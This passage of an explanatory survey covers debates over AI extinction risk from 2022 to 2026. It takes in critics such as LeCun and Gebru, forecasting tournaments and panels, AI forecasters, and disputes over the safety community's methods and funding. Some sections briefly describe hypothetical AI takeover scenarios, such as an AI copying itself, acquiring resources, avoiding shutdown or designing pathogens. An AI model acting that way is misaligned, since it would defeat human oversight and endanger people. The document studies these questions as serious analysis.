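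Their change of mind is good evidence that the systems of 2022 and 2023 were better than leading experts had expected. It is weaker evidence for any particular date, because both men were reacting to the same few systems and neither published a model showing how he derived his timeline from them. LeCun saw the same systems and, in an interview with TIME, dismissed fears of extinction as "preposterous".

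### Do present systems lack something essential?

The most common technical objection has been that existing AI lacks something that scaling up won't supply. LeCun has developed it in most detail. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says there is "no question" that machines will one day match people in every domain, but he doesn't think language models will do so. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is limited. Nobody can do this for every possible next frame of a video, so a system that learns about the physical world has to ignore most of the detail and predict something more abstract.

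LeCun also thinks that an intelligent machine needs a world model, which predicts what will happen next given the present state of the world and a possible action. With one, a machine could plan for situations it had never met. Language models, he argues, have to be trained for each kind of situation and give nonsensical answers when a question falls too far outside their training. He left Meta to build world models at a startup called AMI Labs. In July 2026, he was still calling language models a dead end, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

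The best reply is that developers can add what is missing. LeCun grants that some newer systems, which he says are no longer pure language models, produce many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them. He considers this a primitive form of planning. He could therefore be right about pure language models, and his claim could still be a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, because laboratories can build other kinds of systems. The same is true of Ng's claim that human-level AI needed new algorithms. Two years after he made it, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind almost every large language model since.

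Russell was more surprised by researchers who thought human-level AI was impossible. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he points out that the field had traditionally defended itself against that claim.

In a 2020 article, Oren Etzioni named four "canaries", abilities that would be early signs that human-level AI was approaching. He thought none of them was close. *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints the article with a LessWrong user's objections.

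| Etzioni's canary | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Talking in depth about a rich topic | Reached; chatbots do this every day |
| Driving as well as people | Partly reached; driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities |
| Doing a doctor's job across a wide range of cases | Partly reached; AI has beaten doctors at diagnosing difficult simulated cases, but none does the whole job |
| Deciding for itself what to learn and how | Partly reached; AI agents design and run experiments, mostly towards goals that people set |

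Etzioni had shown how weak AI was at conversation by telling Amazon's popular assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit in his bag because it was too large. Alexa couldn't work out what "it" referred to. Better systems already existed, however. A LessWrong commenter replied that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had already raised the best score on such sentences from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92% for people.

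Etzioni also expected "ample time" to design off-switches once a canary had died. The LessWrong user thought this contradicted the rest of the article, since a canary's death was supposed to mean that human-level AI was near. ChatGPT came out less than three years after the article, so at least one canary's warning period has already begun.

Later systems have made several of the objectors' other claims out of date too. Machine translation is now far better than Ng described, but his point about how people learn has held up better, because the models still need vastly more text than a person does. LeCun told TIME that the fashion for language models would "soon" hit a dead end, and it hasn't. He has also admitted that he was surprised by how well predicting text works, because he had expected progress to come from video.

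LeCun now makes a narrower claim. Speaking in Seoul in October 2026, he said AI mostly replays what people already know, except in mathematics and software, according to *Yann LeCun: "AI ruling humanity is science fiction"* (Park, 2026). Those exceptions matter a great deal to anyone who expects an intelligence explosion, because AI research is largely mathematics and software. LeCun thinks AI will improve gradually and separately in many fields, so that no system will suddenly become powerful enough to take over.

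### Distraction and company interests

Other critics object to the attention that extinction gets. Ng said in 2017 that hype about evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of lost jobs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). Etzioni worried about unfair criminal sentencing and credit scores. The pause letter cited in its support a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors, who replied that AI was already harming people and that hypothetical future minds drew attention away from this harm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the same complaint about effective altruism, and an objection from Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, that merely asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea.

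The distraction argument assumes that attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to another. In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI destroying humanity made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about the public, but it doesn't show that legislators, journalists and funders divide their limited time and money equally well. The argument also gives no reason to think that advanced AI is far off or safe.

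Critics also say that talk of extinction helps AI companies. Asterisk's *Why Worry?*, written by people who were themselves worried about AI, accepted that it was reasonable to ask whether the warnings were "groundless Silicon Valley hype", or whether to trust people whose careers depended on AI or on protecting the world from it. Gebru, who won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026, makes this charge most forcefully. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she argues that company leaders market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves and escape liability under existing laws. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, adds that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and military AI while executives get rich.

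This charge has some support from 2023, when the heads of the leading companies signed the statement that required no action from them but didn't sign the letter that would have interrupted their work. But company interests can't explain the warnings from Hinton, who gave up his job at Google, or from Bengio and Russell, who worked at universities. Nor can they explain MIRI's warnings, which began long before any of these companies had a product to sell.

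LeCun disagrees with Gebru about whether the warnings help the industry. He told Forlini that Altman and Amodei had terrified the public, and called this "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both could be partly right, since warnings that frighten the public may still impress investors and officials.

### The TESCREAL argument

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, published a broader attack on the movement behind the warnings. They called it TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was the optimistic transhumanism of the 1990s mailing lists. Cosmists look forward to spreading intelligence through the universe, and longtermists give great moral weight to people in the far future.

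Gebru and Torres argue that these seven ideologies share members and ideas, and that they descend from twentieth-century eugenics, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They believe that the same outlook drives the race to build AGI, whether its followers promise utopia or warn of extinction. They also argue that engineers normally specify what a system is for and test whether it does that safely, but that nobody can write such a specification for a machine meant to do everything. They would rather developers built systems with narrow, defined purposes.

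The rationalist community grew partly out of transhumanist mailing lists, and people who feared AGI helped fund the companies that are trying to build it. Timelines Wiki records that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In 2022 a team from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a prominent effective altruist, led a large investment in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

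But a shared history doesn't give people the same beliefs. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about almost every important question about an intelligence explosion, and Toby Ord came to AI from a charity for the world's poorest people. Many members of these groups want to stop the race to AGI. A forecast's origins also don't show whether it is accurate. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds because of what language models could do, and that evidence doesn't depend on transhumanism.

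The engineering argument holds despite these objections because it doesn't depend on anyone's ideology. Russell had similarly argued in 2019 that designers could never write down a complete and correct objective for a powerful machine. Companies test general-purpose models before release, but they can test only a small part of what the models might do.

Gebru and LeCun still dislike the movement in 2026, for different reasons. LeCun calls effective altruism "super toxic" and says that its followers in AI laboratories suffer from "paranoia", but he is trying to build human-level AI himself. Gebru rejects that goal altogether. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she discusses the environmental damage from AI data centres, which she doesn't think are really necessary.

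## Superforecasters and AI risk experts compare forecasts, 2022 to 2026

People who feared advanced AI and people who thought the fear overblown had argued mostly in articles, interviews and open letters, where nobody measured the accuracy of their predictions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute paid people from both groups to forecast the same events, explain their reasons and try to persuade each other. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had studied the accuracy of experts' predictions since the 1980s, was one of the researchers behind the project.

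### How forecasters keep score

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, traces Tetlock's work to his surprise that respected analysts disagreed so deeply about how the Cold War was going. Their disagreement made it unclear what qualified them as experts. Tetlock asked nearly 300 experts for numerical forecasts and later compared these with what happened. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts did little better than simple rules, such as assuming nothing would change.

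From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament on world events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, used thousands of volunteers and won. Each year the team picked out roughly the most accurate 2%, called them superforecasters and had them work together. They mostly stayed accurate the next year, so luck can't explain much of their success. A company called Good Judgment now sells their forecasts.

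Tournaments often use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a government a 70% chance of falling by December. She scores 0.09 if it falls and 0.49 if it survives. If 70% is what she really believes, she expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% would give her an expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is what she would get by answering 50% to everything. Her best strategy is to be honest.

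The score is much less useful for unlikely events in the distant future. Suppose one person puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 3% and another puts it at 0.4%. Their forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, and they would then get 0.0009 and 0.000016, both excellent scores. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should then favour the second by only 50.7% to 49.3%.

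Metaculus opened this kind of forecasting to everyone in 2015. It usually combines users' predictions into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. Users forecast AGI as well as elections and epidemics, but nobody can score an AGI forecast until the question closes, so their track records come almost entirely from other subjects. In 2022, members of the Samotsvety forecasting team estimated about a 25% chance that AI with goals its makers didn't intend would carry out a catastrophic takeover by 2100.

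### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease, climate or existential risk in general. They worked through 59 questions in four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Participants discussed the questions in teams that contained only experts or only superforecasters.
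3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams.
4. Each team read another team's arguments, and its members made their final forecasts.

The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that would have answers within a few years, and gave prizes for written arguments that helped other people forecast well. For questions about 2050 and 2100, they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer and scored better the closer they came. This let the organisers pay people without waiting for the outcomes. There is some evidence that people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at short-range forecasting, but nobody knows whether they are also better at forecasting eighty years ahead.

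A "catastrophe" meant an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the main results. The last two rows of the table come from a follow-up survey that only some participants answered.

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
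| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 (follow-up group) | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 (follow-up group) | 1% | 6% |

The experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Different AI timelines explain only a little of this. When respondents to the follow-up survey assumed AGI by 2070, the ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' fell only from nine to six. Only about 20 AI experts answered, so the ratios are rough. The two groups also gave almost the same forecasts of AI's scores on three standard tests by 2030. They disagreed mainly about what AGI would do once it existed.

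Many sceptics thought it would be extremely hard for anything to kill nearly everyone. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand people belong to tribes with no outside contact. Sceptics argued that an AI trying to avoid being switched off would have little reason to hunt these people down, and that armies would fight back. Participants who were more worried replied that an AI could design a pathogen, that people would hand over control of important systems because doing so was efficient, and that sudden progress might leave only a few chances to correct a mistake. The sceptics' argument is much stronger against extinction than against catastrophe. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, more than five times their figure for extinction.

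### Why so few people changed their minds

Few participants, even among the most active, changed their forecasts much. Some blamed the format, in which people posted written comments under mostly anonymous usernames. One participant often waited more than a week for a reply and by then had forgotten his own reasoning. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters.

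Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most, thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions. He would have focused on a few, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many of his fellow superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype as before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the small fraction of participants he met. Scott Alexander quotes his account at length in *The Extinction Tournament*.

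The experts weren't a representative sample either. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already worry about extinction are probably more willing to spend months discussing it. The organisers also gave everyone a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%, and this may have moved some answers towards 5%.

Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. This may be only weak support for the sceptics, because superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups predicted experts' answers about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other, so they may have done better because they were already familiar with each other's views.

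Other forecasters with good records saw more danger. In summer 2022, Metaculus users put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 30%, compared with the superforecasters' 9%. A commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that Metaculus and Samotsvety had both done unusually well in Alexander's forecasting contests and gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that this was a tiny sample. Metaculus is popular with rationalists, so its users' worry about AI may reflect their community more than their skill.

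Alexander had put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%. He found the tournament hard to dismiss because it combined expertise, good forecasting records and reasonable incentives, but he thought many of the arguments McCluskey reported were poor. He lowered his estimate to 20–25%. The tournament can't show which estimate is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on the 38 shorter-term questions that had answers by mid-2025.

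### A longer argument between fewer people

The institute next ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. This was closer to what McCluskey had wanted. In spring 2023, 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks on AI alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports each group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100. It was 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics.

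Participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind. A crux was useful only if it would be answered by 2030. For each candidate, participants said how likely each answer was and what they would believe about the risk after learning it. The researchers could then calculate how much the answer would narrow the gap between the two groups on average. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar organisation would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The groups were about 20 percentage points apart, and participants expected the answer to narrow that gap by only one point.

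Neither group moved far towards the other. The researchers found little sign that the disagreement came from people failing to engage with each other's arguments or misunderstanding them, and different expectations about the next few years of AI progress explained little of it. The groups differed far more about the long run. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Many sceptics were therefore not confident that AI would turn out well, even though they gave it almost no chance of destroying humanity this century.

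The researchers attributed much of the remaining disagreement to differences in worldview. The sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes and wanted strong evidence before expecting something unprecedented. The concerned participants thought creating minds more capable than ours would be so unusual that past experience was a poor guide. Another eight weeks of discussion probably wouldn't have resolved this disagreement, which Hanson and Yudkowsky also had in 2008.

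The organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so the 20% and 0.12% figures don't represent experts or superforecasters in general. The study is better evidence about why people disagree. It also makes short comments and too many questions a less likely explanation for the failure to agree in 2022.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute began surveying a much larger group every month, in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It plans to continue until 2028 so that it can follow how opinions change and check many of the forecasts. At its launch the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 specialists in AI policy and 60 superforecasters. About 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

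The four expert professions turned out to have very similar views. In the first three surveys, only 32 of 408 comparisons between them showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Individual experts disagreed widely, though. When the panel forecast whether AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems, by 2040, the most confident quarter gave at least 81% and the least confident quarter no more than 30%. (AI solved one in 2026.)

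In the survey of April and May 2026, superforecasters and experts both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the superforecasters' median year for it was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected a machine to pass a Turing test in 2060, and the experts expected it in 2045. The survey and the tournament had different participants and questions, so the reversal may not mean much, but superforecasters no longer stand out as the group that expects AI to take longer.

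In the same survey, the experts and superforecasters forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, the experts gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The institute had earlier used the Industrial Revolution as an example of level 9, so the combined probability of levels 9 and 10 is close to a forecast of transformative AI by 2040. The experts gave these two levels about 35%, and the superforecasters gave them 32%.

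That is higher than their forecast for AGI, which works out to about 20% by 2039 (an 80% chance this century, with a quarter of that probability falling by 2039). The comparison is only approximate because the institute reports one result as an average and the other as a median, but many experts seem to think AI could transform the world before it meets the panel's demanding definition of AGI.

The panel also forecast when AI would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 2028 from the superforecasters, 2030 from the experts and 2037 from the public.

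### When a share of votes became a probability

The institute misreported one of LEAP's first published results. Panellists read three descriptions of the world in 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid AI progress, and estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each as closest to reality. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes every human software engineer. The average expert answered 23% for this scenario, and the institute reported that as a 23% chance that it would happen.

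A predicted share of votes isn't a probability. One panellist might be certain that the world will end up between the moderate and rapid descriptions and that 40% of the panel will vote for rapid. Another might see a 40% chance that everyone votes for rapid and a 60% chance that nobody does. Both would answer 40%, but only the second thinks rapid could win a majority. Even a unanimous vote would show only that the panel judged rapid the closest of the three descriptions, since the question didn't require all of it to come true.

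A commenter on the EA Forum pointed out the problem in November 2025, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal raised it with the institute. The institute changed its report to give 23% as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. Titotal then published a full explanation of the error.

The original figure can still be read as a probability, because a panellist's expected share of the vote is also the chance that a randomly chosen member will pick that scenario. If nearly everyone ends up agreeing on which description fits best, that chance is close to the probability that the scenario wins. But the descriptions combine several very different achievements, so a split vote in 2030 is likely. The AGI question of spring 2026 avoids this error because respondents give the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, though their answers are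 still forecasts of the panel's opinion rather than of AGI itself.

### AI forecasters

By 2026 AI systems were competing with superforecasters. An AI forecaster usually consists of one or more language models and a program that manages the research. The system built by the company Cassi AI splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, discards irrelevant results and has several models make forecasts. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

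The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on a test called ForecastBench. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still led, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model. A forecaster would get those scores by always assigning the correct answer a probability of about 72% and 68%, respectively. Nate Silver had predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two years.

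Cowen's guess was much closer. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites. These questions need more judgement than those about share prices or other regular data.

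Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, objected in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, working largely alone and hardly updating them, whereas Good Judgment normally has them work in teams and update often. The institute also had to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

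Good Judgment also suspected that some systems were copying the market prices that ForecastBench showed them. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested all 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that none, including the superforecasters' median, had reliably beaten the market price. ForecastBench therefore gives little evidence that humans or AI systems can improve on a market.

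Metaculus runs contests on new questions and hides the human forecasts from the bots. It compares ten of its best forecasters, whom it calls Pros, with a team of the ten best bots. In these scores, zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative number means that the humans won:

| Season | Bots' average score | Statistically clear human win? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
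| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

These results don't rely on an old human baseline, and like ForecastBench's, they show that the gap between humans and bots has almost closed. The humans may still be slightly ahead. Metaculus reports that in spring they did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but when the bots won, it was often by a larger margin. In summer, four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

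Some human forecasters have changed their minds about how well AI can forecast. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that he thought they were close, mainly because an AI could do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, a system built by Preseen, a company he works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

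Success on ordinary questions may not carry over to other kinds. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes three kinds that remain largely untested, including conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win an election, and causal ones. About a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Causal questions are harder still, because a bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue without their having caused it. The institute is testing both kinds with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

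The third is AI progress. Alexander writes that human and AI superforecasters have underestimated it every year, although some experts don't think this shows a special problem. In summer 2026 the superforecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a public dashboard on which several language models estimate the chances of various catastrophes, including those caused by AI (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). For comparison, LEAP's experts see a 0.3% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance that it will by 2050. The models may eventually produce better estimates than people do, but their good results so far come from questions that are answered within months, and a forecast of catastrophe by 2050 also depends on how fast AI will improve.

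## Disputes over the forecasting community's methods and authority, 2022 to 2026

By 2023 journalists and officials were quoting the community's estimates of when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to kill everyone. Social scientists began to study how the people making these estimates form their beliefs, and other critics asked whether governments should use the numbers. Successful forecasters and long-standing rationalists made some of the harshest criticisms.

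### A sociological study of AI safety

In April 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" in the journal First Monday. An epistemic culture is the set of practices a group uses to decide what it knows. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina made the idea well known in the 1990s by comparing particle physicists with molecular biologists, who settle questions in very different ways.

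Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They examine four parts of it: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Their introduction follows an imaginary computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* with a campus group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers posted online. The student then realises that the same community increasingly shapes how companies, universities and governments think about AI.

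The four parts reinforce one another. A forecast that AI will arrive soon gives students a reason to choose careers in safety. Their research then appears on the forums, where later forecasters read it, and prizes attract more people to write there. Insiders describe some of these links. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, defending his field in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, pointed out that the organisation 80,000 Hours uses timeline forecasts in its career advice. People who follow that advice may later answer surveys as experts. Many of the experts in the institute's 2022 tournament had attended effective altruism meetups.

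Evidence about a community's practices can show how a belief might spread through it whether or not the belief is true, but not that the belief is false or how many people hold it for social reasons. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine neighbouring groups in depth, so they can't say whether AI safety is more closed than AI ethics or academic economics, which have their own funders and career paths.

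The study appeared in a special issue that was openly critical of the AI industry and also contained Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL argument. Ahmed and Torres, who both contributed to the special issue, discussed it with Burrell and Metcalf in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Ahmed has since gone further. According to the hosts of *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she thinks the community keeps reproducing its own sense of urgency, and that much of this urgency comes from American hostility to China. Fear of China may explain some recent support for racing to build AI, but it doesn't explain the community's origins well, because Yudkowsky and his circle were worried about AI long before China was a serious competitor.

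One rationalist who read the study's introduction complained that they couldn't find the main point. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is a more useful challenge. It draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, who were more divided than an outsider might expect. This is evidence against the idea of a community with one set of conclusions. It is weaker evidence against a shared culture, since people can disagree about almost everything while using the same methods, as Hanson and Yudkowsky did in 2008.

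### Who pays for the forecasts

Effective altruist donors have put nearly $100 million into forecasting, according to *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a post by a forecaster who was once top-ranked on the prediction market Manifold. The Forecasting Research Institute received tens of millions of dollars, and Metaculus receives millions a year. Much of this money came from donors who already believed that AI was dangerous, so critics can reasonably ask whether these donors were paying to hear their own opinions repeated.

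In September 2022 Nick Beckstead of the FTX Future Fund, the cryptocurrency exchange's grant-making body, published three of his own probabilities. The fund offered to pay for essays that persuaded it to change them. In the table, "AI catastrophe" refers to what Beckstead called "misalignment x-risk", meaning that humanity goes extinct, or loses much of its future potential, because it has lost control of AGI.

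| Question | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

Beckstead said that the figures were what he considered fair betting odds and did not come from well-tested models. At 20%, for example, he would have considered it fair to risk $1 to win $4 if AGI arrived by 2043. He wanted to use the prizes to test the common complaint that experts could easily explain what was wrong with this speculation but didn't bother to.

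The competition awarded prizes for persuading Beckstead, whether or not the argument was correct. The fund knew that entrants might not trust it to admit a mistake worth tens of millions of dollars, so it asked Good Judgment to choose a panel of superforecasters who could recommend prizes for essays the fund had wrongly passed over.

The rules partly support Ahmed's account of the community. The fund told entrants to post on the EA Forum, LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, although they could publish elsewhere and submit a form. It relied on trusted researchers to pick out the entries to take seriously. Its examples of past work that would have deserved a prize were by Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Cotra, Carlsmith and Karnofsky. But the fund also offered $1.5 million for a convincing argument that AI was no great threat, which a group that only wanted agreement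 is unlikely to have done.

The experiment was never completed. FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would probably not be paid.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a smaller version with $225,000 in prizes. Schukraft reported 135 entries in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. At least four of the six winners argued that AI would arrive later or be less dangerous. For example, one of the two top prizes went to an essay arguing that investors in financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its 2022 tournament, which it called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

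These awards are good evidence that Open Philanthropy tolerated disagreement and paid for it, but they don't show that the disagreement affected its grants. Schukraft noted that the judges did not accept every conclusion they rewarded, and reported no change in Open Philanthropy's own probabilities. The institute also wasn't independent of Open Philanthropy, which had recommended $6.3 million in grants to it in December 2022, after the tournament but before the award.

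### Forums instead of journals

Forecasters and safety researchers often post their work on a forum or their own website and let readers criticise it afterwards, whereas academic journals and conferences send papers to specialists before publishing them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the benefits and drawbacks of this practice. Even this criticism of the network came from a publication inside it, since Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

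People who defend publishing on forums without peer review usually cite speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science also works badly. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some have ChatGPT write their reviews. Most machine learning researchers now put their papers online before review, so publishing on forums is less unusual than it would be in medicine.

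Forums were also more open to unusual claims. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics considered the people worried about existential risk "very fringe". Journal editors would probably not have known how to handle Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate or Cotra's 200-page draft. This is a strong defence of the choices people made in 2008, but it has weakened since AI safety became a popular subject in computer science departments.

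In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities had given him for avoiding the main machine learning conferences. Some didn't know how to write that kind of paper, and some were too busy. Others said everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. That last reason is a poor one for avoiding outside review, because the most useful reviewers are people the author wouldn't have thought to ask.

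The small size of the field makes this worse. Many of its researchers, funders and company employees live near each other around San Francisco or in London, and some are friends, housemates or couples. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, before becoming head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled such conflicts of interest in good faith. But academic specialists in language complain that newcomers from the safety world reinvent existing methods because they don't take part in the conferences where they would have learned about them.

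Public review does catch mistakes. An EA Forum commenter noticed that the Forecasting Research Institute had mistaken a share of votes for a probability. The blogger titotal, who pursued that error, also found faults in the model behind AI 2027. But public review depends on volunteers choosing to check, and readers who share an author's assumptions are less likely to question them.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations properly. With so few papers, the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28%, and Navaie classified all the papers himself. New papers are also unlikely to pass this test, since other people can rarely replicate a result before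 it is published. Without a matching sample of ordinary machine learning papers, the pilot can't show that safety research is checked less often.

### The case against using extinction probabilities in policy

The best-known criticism of the community's estimates came from two Princeton computer scientists. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to governments relying on estimates of the chance of extinction, though not to people making them for research or private decisions.

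Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts what people may do, for instance by banning the release of AI models that anyone can download, has to justify this to those who lose by it. A probability alone isn't enough justification, so forecasters must be able to explain how they arrived at it. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are only three ways to justify a probability, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

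Forecasters can estimate a risk from a reference class, a set of similar past cases, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. AI has never caused an extinction, and the precedents people have proposed instead, such as animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution, reveal little about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is perfect and that this is a matter of degree, but they think AI is much further from its precedents than wars or elections are from theirs.

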